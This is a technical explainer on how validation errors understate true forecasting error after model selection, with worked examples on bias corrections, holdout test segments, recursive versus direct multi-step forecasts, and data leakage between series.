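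The argument requires every model to be fixed before the validation data come in. Cross-validation uses each observation for fitting in some rounds and for validation in another, which makes a full proof harder. In *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009) prove the result for classification when the inputs contain no information about the outcome, but only conjecture it for regression.

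### How far too low

The size of the shortfall depends on the number of candidates and on the noise in their scores. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with equal true errors and a standard deviation of σ, the lowest one falls short of the true error by these amounts on average:

| Candidates (*M*) | Expected shortfall | $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48 |
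| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15 |
| 24 | 1.95σ | 2.52 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72 |

Many texts quote $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ for the shortfall, but this is an upper bound, and for three candidates it is 75% too high. It also comes from Jensen's inequality. Let $Z_k$ be the amount by which score *k* falls below the true error, in units of σ. For any positive *t*,

$$e^{t\,E[\max_k Z_k]} \le E\left[e^{t \max_k Z_k}\right] \le \sum_{k=1}^{M} E\left[e^{tZ_k}\right] = M e^{t^2/2}$$

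Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives $E[\max_k Z_k] \le (\ln M)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. The derivation does not use independence, so the bound also holds for correlated scores.

Validation scores nearly always move together because all the candidates forecast the same months. An unexpected heatwave, for example, raises every candidate's error and hardly affects the ranking. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a shared part and an individual part with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The shared part averages out over many validation periods. Only the individual part biases the minimum, so σ in the table becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

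Suppose a series has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the validation period is 25 months. A single absolute error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi}$, or 0.60, so the MAE over 25 independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.60/5, or 0.12. Two models whose forecasts typically differ by 0.3 have absolute errors with a correlation of roughly 0.9. At that correlation, the part of the MAE that differs between models has a standard deviation of $0.12\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.038. The lowest of three equally good models' MAEs is on average 0.85 of these standard deviations below their mean, so it is too low by 0.85 × 0.038, or 0.032. With ten models, it is too low by 0.059. The noise alone produces an MAE of 0.80, so the lowest validation error understates the true error by about 4% with three models and 7% with ten.

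A long list of similar candidates can therefore do less harm than a short list of very different ones. Tibshirani and Rosset show this for regressions compared by corrected training error. When each model adds variables to the one before, as models with one, two and three lags do, and the variables have no real effect, the remaining optimism is at most 10 degrees of freedom, however many models there are. Each degree of freedom corresponds to 2σ² in the total squared error, where σ² is now the noise variance, so the limit is 20σ², or 0.016σ² per row for the 1,280 rows of the 20 pooled series in the earlier example. If the analyst can instead pick any subset of *p* unrelated variables, Breiman roughly calculated in 1992 that the optimism is about 0.84*p*σ², which grows without limit as *p* increases.

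### One choice per series or one for all

The grouping method in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* picks the lowest validation error separately for each series, from as many as ten models in the tests on business, economic and tourism data.

Averaging over 1,000 series does not remove the bias. If three models are equally good for every series, the lowest validation MAE for each series has an expected shortfall of 0.032, and so does the average over all 1,000. Averaging reduces only the random scatter around that value. The average validation MAE would have a standard error of about 0.004, and adding more series would reduce this further without changing the bias.

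The same conclusion follows from counting the possible groupings. There are $3^{1000}$ ways to assign 1,000 series to three models, and the algorithm in effect searches among them for the lowest average error. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of series, but $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ grows at the same rate, because *M* is 3 raised to the number of series.

The result is very different if the forecaster makes one choice for the whole collection, for example the number of lags in a single global model, and makes it by the average error. Averaging then comes before the minimum. Over 1,000 independent series, the part of the noise that differs between settings falls from 0.038 to 0.0012. López-Oriona and colleagues compared 24 combinations of *K* and *l* in one simulation. A single choice among 24 equally good settings would be biased by 1.95 × 0.0012, or about 0.002:

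| Choice | Noise that differs between candidates | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One of 3 models, separately for each series | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| One of 10 models, separately for each series | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| One of 24 settings, for all 1,000 series together | 0.0012 | 0.002 |

The 0.002 figure does not apply when *K* is chosen by *J*/*n*, the average validation error after grouping, because *J*/*n* already includes the shortfall from every series. *J*/*n* would be 0.059 lower with ten groups than with one even if all ten models forecast equally well.

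These figures assume that the scores are roughly normal, which is reasonable for an average of 25 errors. They also assume that the models are equally good and fixed in advance, whereas the grouping algorithm refits them after every reassignment. If the series come from different processes, most series have one clearly better model, which would usually have the lowest validation error without any luck, so the shortfall is smaller.

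If either of the other two assumptions fails, the bias is larger instead. When errors in neighbouring months resemble each other, 25 months contain less information than 25 independent errors, so the scores are noisier. When the series share shocks, averaging over 1,000 of them removes less noise. If the part of the noise that differs between settings has a correlation of only 0.05 between series, the average is as noisy as one over 20 independent series, and the bias of a single choice among 24 settings rises from 0.002 to 0.017.

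### An understated error or a bad choice

Luck in the validation period can make the quoted error too low and can also lead the forecaster to pick an inferior model. With two candidates, each of these separate problems has a simple formula. Let Δ be the difference between their true errors and τ the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between their scores. If the noise is normally distributed, the chosen model's validation error understates its true error by $\tau\varphi(\Delta/\tau)$ on average, where φ is the standard normal density. Sometimes choosing the worse model increases the true error by $\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/\tau)$ on average, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

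| True difference Δ | Understatement | Loss from wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40τ | 0 |
| 1τ | 0.24τ | 0.16τ |
| 2τ | 0.05τ | 0.05τ |
| 3τ | 0.004τ | 0.004τ |

When the models are equally good, the lowest validation error understates future error the most, even though any of the models would forecast equally well. A forecaster can therefore choose a good model and still report an error that is far too low.

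Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define both problems for automatic tuning, in which a program tries one configuration of a model after another and always keeps the one with the lowest validation error so far. Write $\lambda_t^*$ for the configuration in the lead after *t* trials. They call the understatement meta-overfitting:

$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{val}(\lambda_t^*)$$

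Overtuning is the loss from having moved on from a better configuration that was in the lead earlier:

$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

Suppose three successive leaders have validation errors of 1.20, 1.10 and 1.00, and true errors of 1.30, 1.15 and 1.25. Meta-overfitting at the end is 0.25, the gap between the third leader's true and validation errors. Overtuning is 0.10, because the third leader's true error is that much higher than the second's. To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement in true error that any leader made on the first. Here that improvement is 0.15, so the relative overtuning is 0.67. They call overtuning severe when this ratio is above 1, which means the tuned model is worse than the configuration the program started from.

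A reanalysis of tuning runs from seven published collections found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs, relative overtuning below 0.1 in 70%, and severe overtuning in about 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001 on the test data, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues reasonably excluded these runs because dividing by an improvement near zero gives meaningless ratios. But the excluded runs include any in which the first configuration was the best leader and tuning only made things worse, so 10% may be too low for tuning in general. The tasks were also mostly classification and regression on tables of data, and none involved forecasting.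 Forecasters can conclude from the study that bad choices are usually mild and occasionally serious, but they can't assume the same percentages apply to forecasting.

One collection contained 14,400 runs, each trying 500 configurations. With 500 rows of data, a simple linear classifier and one random validation set, estimated accuracy on new data was about 3.0 percentage points lower than validation had suggested. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the gap to 0.2 points. More data reduced both this gap and overtuning, and more flexible models increased both.

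Some tuning programs draw a new random validation set for every configuration instead of using the same one throughout. Schneider and colleagues found that this made the understatement larger but led to better choices in runs that scored each configuration on a single validation set with one particular accuracy measure. The larger understatement fits the calculation above, because candidates measured on different rows share less of their noise, so more of it affects the minimum. Schneider and colleagues consider the understatement a minor matter in tuning, because the program uses validation errors only to rank configurations. That is reasonable for a program that only ranks, but the understatement still matters to a shop that uses the lowest validation error to plan its stock.

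Cawley and Talbot (2010) had already described both problems in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They drew 1,000 small data sets from a known process and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation. The cross-validation error fell with every tuning step, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit chance features of the sample.

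Cawley and Talbot found the same on real data with two versions of the classifier, a simpler one with a single scale setting for all inputs and a flexible one with a separate setting for each input. The flexible version includes the simpler one as a special case, so with ideal tuning it could never do worse. Yet the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 data sets. On heart disease data, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but misclassified 22.8% of new patients, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one. Cawley and Talbot conclude that a criterion for choosing models needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be right on average. A criterion that is too high by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly.

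### Corrections without a test segment

In each round of nested cross-validation, the analyst sets aside one part of the data, tunes and selects a model on the rest, and measures its error on the part set aside. Cawley and Talbot compared this with the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating the tuned model. The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 data sets, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. The largest difference was on breast cancer data, where the error was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% with nested validation.

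The nested figure measures the error of the procedure for choosing a model, since each round may select a different one. It also takes a lot of computation, because with ten outer rounds the analyst runs the full search ten more times. For the grouping method, each search reruns the algorithm from all its random starts. In forecasting, each outer part must also come later than the data used for choosing, so it is in effect a small test segment.

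Tibshirani and Tibshirani propose a correction that needs no further fitting. It uses the errors that cross-validation has already produced in each part of the data, or fold. Let $e_f(\theta)$ be the error of candidate θ in fold *f*, $\hat\theta$ the candidate with the lowest average over all *F* folds, and $\hat\theta_f$ the candidate with the lowest error in fold *f* alone. The estimated bias is

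$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\left[e_f(\hat\theta) - e_f(\hat\theta_f)\right]$$

The idea is that the winner of a single fold owes its low error to luck in that fold, much as the overall winner owes part of its low average to luck in the whole data set. Here is an invented example with three candidates and three folds:

| Fold | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest | B minus lowest |
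|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Model B wins with an average of 1.1. The estimated bias is 0.1, so the corrected error is 1.2.

In genetic data from 128 tissue samples, half the samples were used for fitting and choosing, and the lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%. The correction raised this by 2.7 percentage points to 7.4%, compared with an error of 8% on the other half. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

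The correction can also be too large. Each fold contains only a fraction of the data, so its errors are noisier than the averages over all folds, and the lowest of them falls further below the true error. If all candidates are equally good and the folds are independent, the estimated bias is $\sqrt{F} - 1$ times the real bias, which is 2.2 times with ten folds and 1.2 times with five. In Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations, the ratios were close to this, at 2.1 and 1.3, for a classifier that predicts from the most similar known cases. For several other classifiers, the correction was more accurate than the formula implies.

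Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, corrects the lowest cross-validation error in a way that accounts for the size of the folds. Guan takes the best candidate in each fold, subtracts its error there from its error in the other folds, averages these differences and divides by $\sqrt{F}$, where $F$ is the number of folds. In a simulation with 100 observations, 2,000 inputs and no real relationship between inputs and outcome, every classifier has a true error of 50%. The lowest cross-validation error averaged 44.5%, and the corrected error averaged 49.1%.

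Both corrections assume independent observations, but observations in a time series are rarely independent. A candidate that is lucky in one fold therefore tends to be lucky in the others, which makes its luck hard to distinguish from skill. In an extreme case, if the months fall into consecutive pairs with identical errors and the forecaster puts one month of each pair in each of two folds, the same candidate wins both folds with the same error, and both corrections are zero. Yet the real bias is larger than for independent months, because the validation period contains only half as much information as it seems to. Errors that persist less strongly have the same effect to a smaller degree.

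Persistence is a particular problem for forecasts several steps ahead. Two six-month-ahead forecasts from neighbouring origins share five months of unexpected events. Using blocks of consecutive months as folds reduces the dependence between them, but a series with 25 validation months has room for only a few blocks.

For the grouping method, a forecaster could apply Guan's correction within each series and average the results. The correction for one series would be very noisy, but averaging over 1,000 fairly independent series would greatly reduce that noise. The averaged correction would still not account for the influence of the validation data on the models themselves, which the algorithm fits to groups it formed using those data.

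Iyengar and colleagues calculate the bias from a formula instead of dividing the data. Their criterion extends Akaike's approach from fitting models to making decisions, and it needs only one optimisation where cross-validation needs many. It requires independent observations and detailed knowledge of the cost function and the decision rule. It corrects each decision rule separately, so the lowest corrected cost among many rules is still a minimum over noisy estimates. None of these corrections allows for changes in the process after the data end.

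### When software does the searching

A program can compare thousands of candidates on the same validation period. Xue (2026) argues in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* that such searches enlarge the bias, and that the same is true when a language model proposes forecasting rules and a program keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Each rule may come with a plausible explanation, but a language model can produce these for a great many rules, including ones that fit the past by chance.

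Xue puts the bias of the lowest validation error at the order of

$$\sigma_{\text{val}}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

This is the earlier upper bound, with $\sigma_{\text{val}}/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}$ as the noise in each score. $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent errors that would give an equally precise average. It is much smaller than the number of forecasts *T*, because errors in forecasts made several steps ahead resemble neighbouring errors and whole stretches of a series share the same conditions.

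The effective sample size can matter more than the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 10,000 independent candidates multiplies the expected shortfall by 2.5. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically at longer distances, 1,000 forecasts carry as much information as 53 independent ones, and the shortfall is 4.4 times as large as it would be with independent errors. An automated search over hourly data can therefore have a large bias even with tens of thousands of validation forecasts.

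Xue tested the effect of wider searches using 96 configurations of four kinds of forecasting model. On artificial data, the lowest validation error (a mean squared error) fell from 0.068 with one randomly drawn configuration to 0.0375 with all 96. The chosen model's error on later data fell from 0.760 to 0.606 as the search grew to 16 configurations, then rose to 0.633 with 96. But Xue had deliberately changed the relationship between the components of the series in the later data, and that change probably accounts for most of the gap between 0.0375 and 0.633. A low validation error did not identify models that coped with the change. The experiment does not measure how much of the gap came from choosing the model with the lowest validation error.

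Wide searches sometimes found good rules. On German electricity prices, a search over 120 rules found one with an error of 0.210 in the period after the share of wind and solar power had risen sharply. Over the same period, the error was 0.417 for a standard neural network and 0.178 for a model that Xue built around the known relationship between demand, renewable supply and price.

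## Holding back the last h observations and forecasting them recursively

To measure an error without optimism from fitting or choosing, the forecaster needs values that played no part in either. Remark 2 of *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* sets out a way to get them in four steps:

1. Cut the last *h* values off every series and set them aside as the test segment.
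2. Run the grouping algorithm on the retained values, meaning everything before the cut.
3. Refit the model of each final group to the training and validation periods together.
4. Starting from the last retained value of each series, forecast the *h* held-back values with the model of its group, and average the errors.

Let $x^*_{i,1}, \dots, x^*_{i,h}$ be the held-back values of series *i*, and let $\hat{x}^*_{i,j}$ be the forecast of $x^*_{i,j}$ from the refitted model of its group $c_i$. With the MAE as the measure, step 4 gives

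$$d^*_i = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|x^*_{i,j} - \hat{x}^*_{i,j}\right|, \qquad \text{test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d^*_i$$

This average resembles *J*/*n*, but it does not use the lowest of several errors. Each series already belongs to a group, so only that group's model forecasts it, even if another group's model would have done better on the held-back months.

The last h observations have to be held back first because the algorithm uses every value it receives. If the bicycle shop grouped its complete series and then tested on the last three months, those months would already have influenced which model forecasts which product. The same applies to the number of groups, the number of lags and the random start, so all of these choices belong in step 2.

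After choosing the models and before testing them, the shop refits them on all the data that precede the test segment. If the training and validation periods are separate, the models from the search have not yet been fitted to the validation data. Models fitted to January to June, for example, would have to forecast October without having been fitted to the summer data. After the test, the shop can refit the models on all the data, including the test segment, to forecast the coming months. No data remain to test these final models, so the shop has to use the test error of the previous models as an estimate.

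SAS's *Assessing the Accuracy of the Models*, a documentation page for commercial forecasting software, describes the same sequence under different names. The software chooses the model using a "holdout sample", then merges that sample back into the data and re-estimates the coefficients. It doesn't use the "out-of-sample region" at the end of the series to choose or estimate the model, and it forecasts that region several steps ahead. Users have to request both the sample and the region. By default, the software chooses and evaluates the model on the same data, with one-step errors.

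### Keeping test values out of the preparation

A forecaster can split the series correctly and still let test values influence the models through data preparation. Suppose the shop has lost its September figure and fills the gap with the average of August and October. October is the first test month, so the last retained value now includes half of the first value to be forecast. Rescaling can leak information too. The bicycle sales average 27.6 over the nine retained months and 29.8 over the whole year, so a forecaster who subtracts the yearly average uses the fact that sales stayed high in autumn.

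Hewamalage and colleagues therefore advise splitting the data before normalising it, smoothing it or extracting features. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to weekly influenza figures from ten US regions, calculating the scaling from the training data alone. Because health agencies revise their figures for weeks after first publishing them, the study also used each series as it stood on the forecast date.

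### Averaging over products of different sizes

Suppose the shop also sells about 2,000 inner tubes a month and forecasts them with an MAE of 100. With a bicycle MAE of 2.67, the average over the two products is 51.3, and even perfect bicycle forecasts would lower it only to 50. A series with large errors can dominate the test average in this way, and it can also dominate *J* when the forecaster compares random starts. This doesn't affect how the algorithm assigns a series to a group, because the algorithm compares errors within one series at that step.

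For real data sets with series of different sizes, López-Oriona and colleagues used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the test MAE of each series by the average change between its retained values:

$$\text{MASE}_i = \frac{d^*_i}{\dfrac{1}{L_i - m_i}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m_i+1}^{L_i}\left|x_{i,t} - x_{i,t-m_i}\right|}$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of retained values and $m_i$ is the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, or 1 if there is no season. Without a season, the denominator for the bicycles is the average monthly change from January to September, which is 2.375. The constant-rise method, with its test MAE of 2.67, therefore has a MASE of 1.12. The denominator must exclude test values, because a large jump among them would increase it and make the forecasts look better.

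A method can have a MASE above 1 and still forecast better than repeating the last value. For non-seasonal series, the denominator is a one-step error, while the numerator includes forecasts up to *h* steps ahead, which are harder. On yearly series from the M1 competition, forecast five years ahead, López-Oriona and colleagues' method had an average MASE of 2.13 at best.

They also reported the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the actual value. On the monthly M1 series, grouping lowered the best MASE by 4%, from 0.677 to 0.649, and the best sMAPE by 74%, from 64.8 to 16.6. A forecaster who picked the measure after seeing both results could report either a small gain or a large one. SAS warns that changing the criterion after producing the forecasts can bias them.

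### Three steps with a two-lag model

A one-step model needs recent values as inputs. Beyond the first held-back month, some of those values lie in the test segment, so the forecaster uses predictions in their place. Take this invented model for the bicycles:

$$\hat{x}_t = 3 + 0.2\,x_{t-1} + 0.8\,x_{t-2}$$

It fits the retained months well, with an average one-step error of 0.77. The last two retained values are 34 for August and 35 for September, and the recursive forecasts are

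- **October:** 3 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 34 = 37.2
- **November:** 3 + 0.2 × 37.2 + 0.8 × 35 = 38.44
- **December:** 3 + 0.2 × 38.44 + 0.8 × 37.2 = 40.45

The November calculation uses the October forecast, and the December calculation uses no actual sales at all. If the forecaster instead inserted the true October and November sales, the results would be different:

| Month | Actual | Recursive forecast | Error | Forecast from true values | Error |
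|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 34 | 37.2 | −3.2 | 37.2 | −3.2 |
| November | 38 | 38.44 | −0.44 | 37.8 | 0.2 |
| December | 37 | 40.45 | −3.45 | 37.8 | −0.8 |
| MAE | | | 2.36 | | 1.40 |

The recursive December forecast is 2.65 higher than the forecast made from true values. Nearly all of this difference comes from October, because the October forecast was 3.2 too high and has a weight of 0.8 in the December forecast.

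The 1.40 is a valid estimate of the error one month ahead. But nobody could have made the November and December forecasts behind it in September, because they use true values from earlier test months as inputs. This makes the three-month test three separate one-month tests. A shop that orders for the whole quarter in September should expect an error closer to 2.36.

### How errors grow with distance

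Errors grow with distance even if the forecaster has the perfect model and has neither fitted nor chosen anything. Take Chatfield's process with a known coefficient of 0.8 and independent, normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of 1:

$$X_t = 0.8X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Applying the equation twice gives $X_{n+2} = 0.8^2X_n + 0.8\varepsilon_{n+1} + \varepsilon_{n+2}$. The recursive forecast is $0.8^2x_n$, so it misses by the two shocks. After *h* steps the error is

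$$e_n(h) = \varepsilon_{n+h} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{n+h-1} + \dots + 0.8^{h-1}\varepsilon_{n+1}$$

*Forecasting unstable processes* gives the same kind of weighted sum for models with any number of lags. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}\,e_n(h) = 1 + 0.64 + \dots + 0.64^{h-1} = \frac{1 - 0.64^h}{0.36}$$

The expected absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the square root of this variance:

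| Steps ahead | Variance | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 1.26 |

The mean error over the five steps is 1.09, 36% above the one-step error. This difference comes entirely from the change in forecasting task, not from optimism. Comparing a one-step validation error with a five-step test error would show a gap of this size even without overfitting, and the gap that López-Oriona and colleagues published for their simulations includes such an effect.

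The size of the effect depends on how long shocks last. With a coefficient of 0.3, the mean error over five steps would be only 4% above the one-step error. In a random walk, where the coefficient is 1 and shocks never fade, it would be 68% above, and the error would keep growing with the square root of the forecast distance. With a coefficient of 0.8, the error levels off at 1.33, because observations from far enough back contain almost no information about the value to forecast.

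Errors in the coefficient add to this, and their effect can grow as the forecast goes further ahead. Suppose the forecaster estimates 0.9 instead of 0.8 and the last known value is 2. The one-step forecast is then 1.8 instead of 1.6, which is 0.2 too high. The five-step forecast is 1.18 instead of 0.66, which is about 0.53 too high.

The three-group solution that Ma and colleagues tried on the lane-occupancy data (PEMS-SF), but did not select, passed their one-step validation check and then lost its advantage as the distance grew. The test errors, as mean squared errors multiplied by 100, were:

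| Distance | Pooled model | Three groups | Change | Days forecast better with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (10 minutes) | 12.45 | 11.37 | −8.65% | 90% |
| 3 steps (30 minutes) | 13.91 | 13.53 | −2.79% | 73% |
| 6 steps (60 minutes) | 20.52 | 22.92 | +11.69% | 46% |

An operator who needed forecasts an hour ahead would have done better with the pooled model. A forecaster can look for such a loss before the test by also running the validation forecasts recursively and comparing the models at the horizon that will be used.

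### One model for each step

Direct forecasting avoids feeding predictions back into the model by fitting a separate model for each distance, here one each for October, November and December. With two lags, each row for the December model contains the values for two consecutive months and the value three months after the second.

The nine retained months give seven such rows for the one-step model and five for the three-step model, because the value to predict must also be a retained one. A row with August and September as inputs and December as its outcome would put a test value into the fit. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same rule to share-price volatility. Each direct regression uses the 1,000 most recent days whose outcome was already known at the forecast origin.

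Direct forecasts do better than recursive ones when the one-step model is wrong in a way that affects forecasts further ahead. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the value two steps earlier, plus a shock with variance 1, but the forecaster uses only one lag. Neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so the fitted one-step coefficient is close to zero. Recursive forecasts therefore stay close to the mean, with a mean squared error of about 2.78 two steps ahead. A direct two-step regression on the same input gives a coefficient of about 0.8 and a mean squared error of about 1.

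When the model has the right form, recursive forecasting uses the data more efficiently than direct forecasting. In the one-lag process with coefficient 0.8, estimating the coefficient from 100 observations adds roughly 0.04 to the five-step squared error of 2.48 with recursion, and 0.08 with a direct regression. *Forecasting* (2020) gives the same general rule for linear models and adds that direct forecasting is more robust when the model is incorrect.

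Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, question the common belief that recursion always has more bias and less variance than direct forecasting. Applying the bicycle model twice gives the two-step forecast $3.6 + 0.84x_t + 0.16x_{t-1}$, which is also a linear model with two lags. They prove that, apart from the constant, any such two-step model can be produced by applying some one-step model twice, so in principle the two methods can express the same forecasts.

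Fitting to one-step errors may still not produce the right one-step model. In the example with the missing lag, a coefficient of 0.894 would give the correct two-step forecast, since 0.894² is 0.8, but the one-step regression gives a coefficient near zero.

For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues find that recursion can have less bias and more variance than direct forecasting. They fitted very small neural networks to a standard benchmark series and forecast two steps ahead, repeating each experiment 50 times. Recursion had lower average errors, but its test errors varied more between runs. In their simulations, recursion tended to do better when most of the noise was shocks that carry over into later values, while direct forecasting did better when most of it was measurement error, which biases the one-step model's coefficients.

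Jafari and colleagues compared the two approaches on their influenza data with the same kind of neural network, an LSTM. Their direct version predicted all four weeks at once instead of using four separate models. The mean squared errors were:

| Weeks ahead | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| Average | 0.478 | 0.449 |

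The recursive network ranked second among the study's models for the first week but thirteenth over all four weeks. A forecaster who compared models by their one-step errors would have preferred it to many models that were better a month ahead.

Economic forecasts for Thailand followed a similar pattern. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) found that direct forecasts were not much better than a simple autoregression at one and three months ahead, but clearly better at six and twelve. The direct forecasts came from a different kind of model, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole improvement. The 2026 study forecast volatility recursively with its standard econometric models, citing earlier evidence that recursion is usually more accurate unless the model is badly wrong. *Stratify* (2024) tested existing multi-step strategies and a family of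 new ones on 18 data sets, and some of the new ones were significantly more accurate.

Neither recursive nor direct forecasting is always more accurate, so the forecaster should compare them on validation data at the horizons that matter and choose one before the test. The same test works for both, because direct forecasts also start from the last retained observation and use no later ones.

### The last values must be last in the calendar

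Cutting off the end of every series keeps the future out of the models only if all the series end at the same time. Suppose the shop stopped selling one helmet in June and still sells another. The three months held out for the first helmet are April to June, but the training data for the second includes those months. If a cycling campaign raised all helmet sales in May, a global model could learn this from the second helmet and use it to predict the first helmet's sales.

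Hewamalage and colleagues point out that series in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions do not line up in time, so this can easily happen there. López-Oriona and colleagues held back the last five values of each M3 series, which does not cut all the series at the same date.

Leakage between related series can substantially lower test error. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast Madrid metro passengers without having seen any metro data. When the training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the metro test period, the MAE was 439.14. When the training data continued through that period, the MAE fell by 43% to 248.24.

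The Madrid series were highly correlated, which makes leakage more likely, so Meyer and colleagues tried a more mixed collection. They trained a small model on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 index during the crash of early 2020. Up to the start of May, the average MAE was about 190 when the training data for the seven indices ran to the end of 2020, and 217 when it stopped in December 2019. For the rest of the test period, the errors were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7.

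Meyer and colleagues therefore call for one time barrier across all series, with every test value later than every training value. In a retailer's data, this means splitting every product's series at the same date. A product dropped before that date can help train the models but has no test values.

The Chinatown pedestrian counts need to be split differently, because each series is one day of a single record and the models for early days also learn from later days. The days do not overlap, so a model cannot copy an evening from another series, as it can with the Madrid data. It can still learn pedestrian habits that developed only later in the year, and the published errors do not show how much this helps.

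To test forecasts for future days, the forecaster could set aside the last 30 days and run the grouping on the first 333. Ma and colleagues suggest assigning a new day to a group by comparing the models on the first part of the new series and using the best one for the rest. For Chinatown, the first part would again be hours 1 to 19. The last five hours would then test both the assignment and the forecasts on days that come after all the training data.

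### Matching the test to the forecasts in use

Some users only need to forecast the next step. If the shop orders bicycles every month and receives them within days, it will know October's sales before it forecasts November's. A recursive three-month test would overstate this shop's error, so the shop should test with a rolling origin, which gives 1.40 in the example instead of 2.36. The test is valid as long as the shop has already settled its method and no forecast uses data from the month being forecast or later.

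If delivery takes three months, the shop needs forecasts three months ahead, and the error averaged over all three distances would usually understate the error at that distance. For the process with coefficient 0.8, the five-step mean of 1.09 is too high for one-step forecasts and too low for five-step forecasts. Reporting the error separately for each distance lets users look up the one they need. With longer test segments, the forecaster can also combine both designs by moving the origin forward and making a recursive forecast from each new origin, as Ma and colleagues did.

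The model should also be refitted as often in the test as it will be in use. When Jafari and colleagues refitted one of their neural networks every 200 steps, its average squared error over four weeks was 0.439, compared with 0.422 when they refitted it every 10. A test with frequent refits would therefore slightly understate the error for a health agency that updates its model only every few years.

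Benchmarks do not always match the intended use. Jafari and colleagues criticise a popular influenza benchmark for testing forecasts 24 to 60 weeks ahead, because US health authorities use forecasts a few weeks ahead. Strong results had been reported on that benchmark for one model based on a language model, but it was less accurate than most of the other models at one to four weeks ahead.

The time of day when a forecast is needed can also limit which data the test may use. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts the next day from a summary of the whole current day. The model can't be run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five would get the forecast only after the day it covers has begun. If they need it by five in the afternoon, the test must use only the data available by then.

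## How much of the gap in the published simulation is optimism

López-Oriona and colleagues supported their warning about *J*/*n* with a simulation that measured validation and test errors side by side. In the preprint of *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, they generated 20 series of length 100 from each of three processes in which every value depends on the previous 12. They held back the last 24 values of each series, ran the grouping algorithm with three groups on the other 76, and recorded both errors at every iteration. They did this 1,000 times. These are the averages at three of the eight iterations:

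| Iteration | Validation MAE | Test MAE | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.354 | 1.976 | 0.622 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 1.259 | 0.415 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 1.133 | 0.333 | 1.42 |

The test error is 42% to 49% above the validation error in these rows, and López-Oriona and colleagues take this as corroborating their warning.

A run leaves the averages once its groups stop changing, so later rows cover fewer runs. The groups stopped changing after 3.6 iterations on average and never took more than eight. The last row averages only the few runs that lasted longest, which may not be typical.

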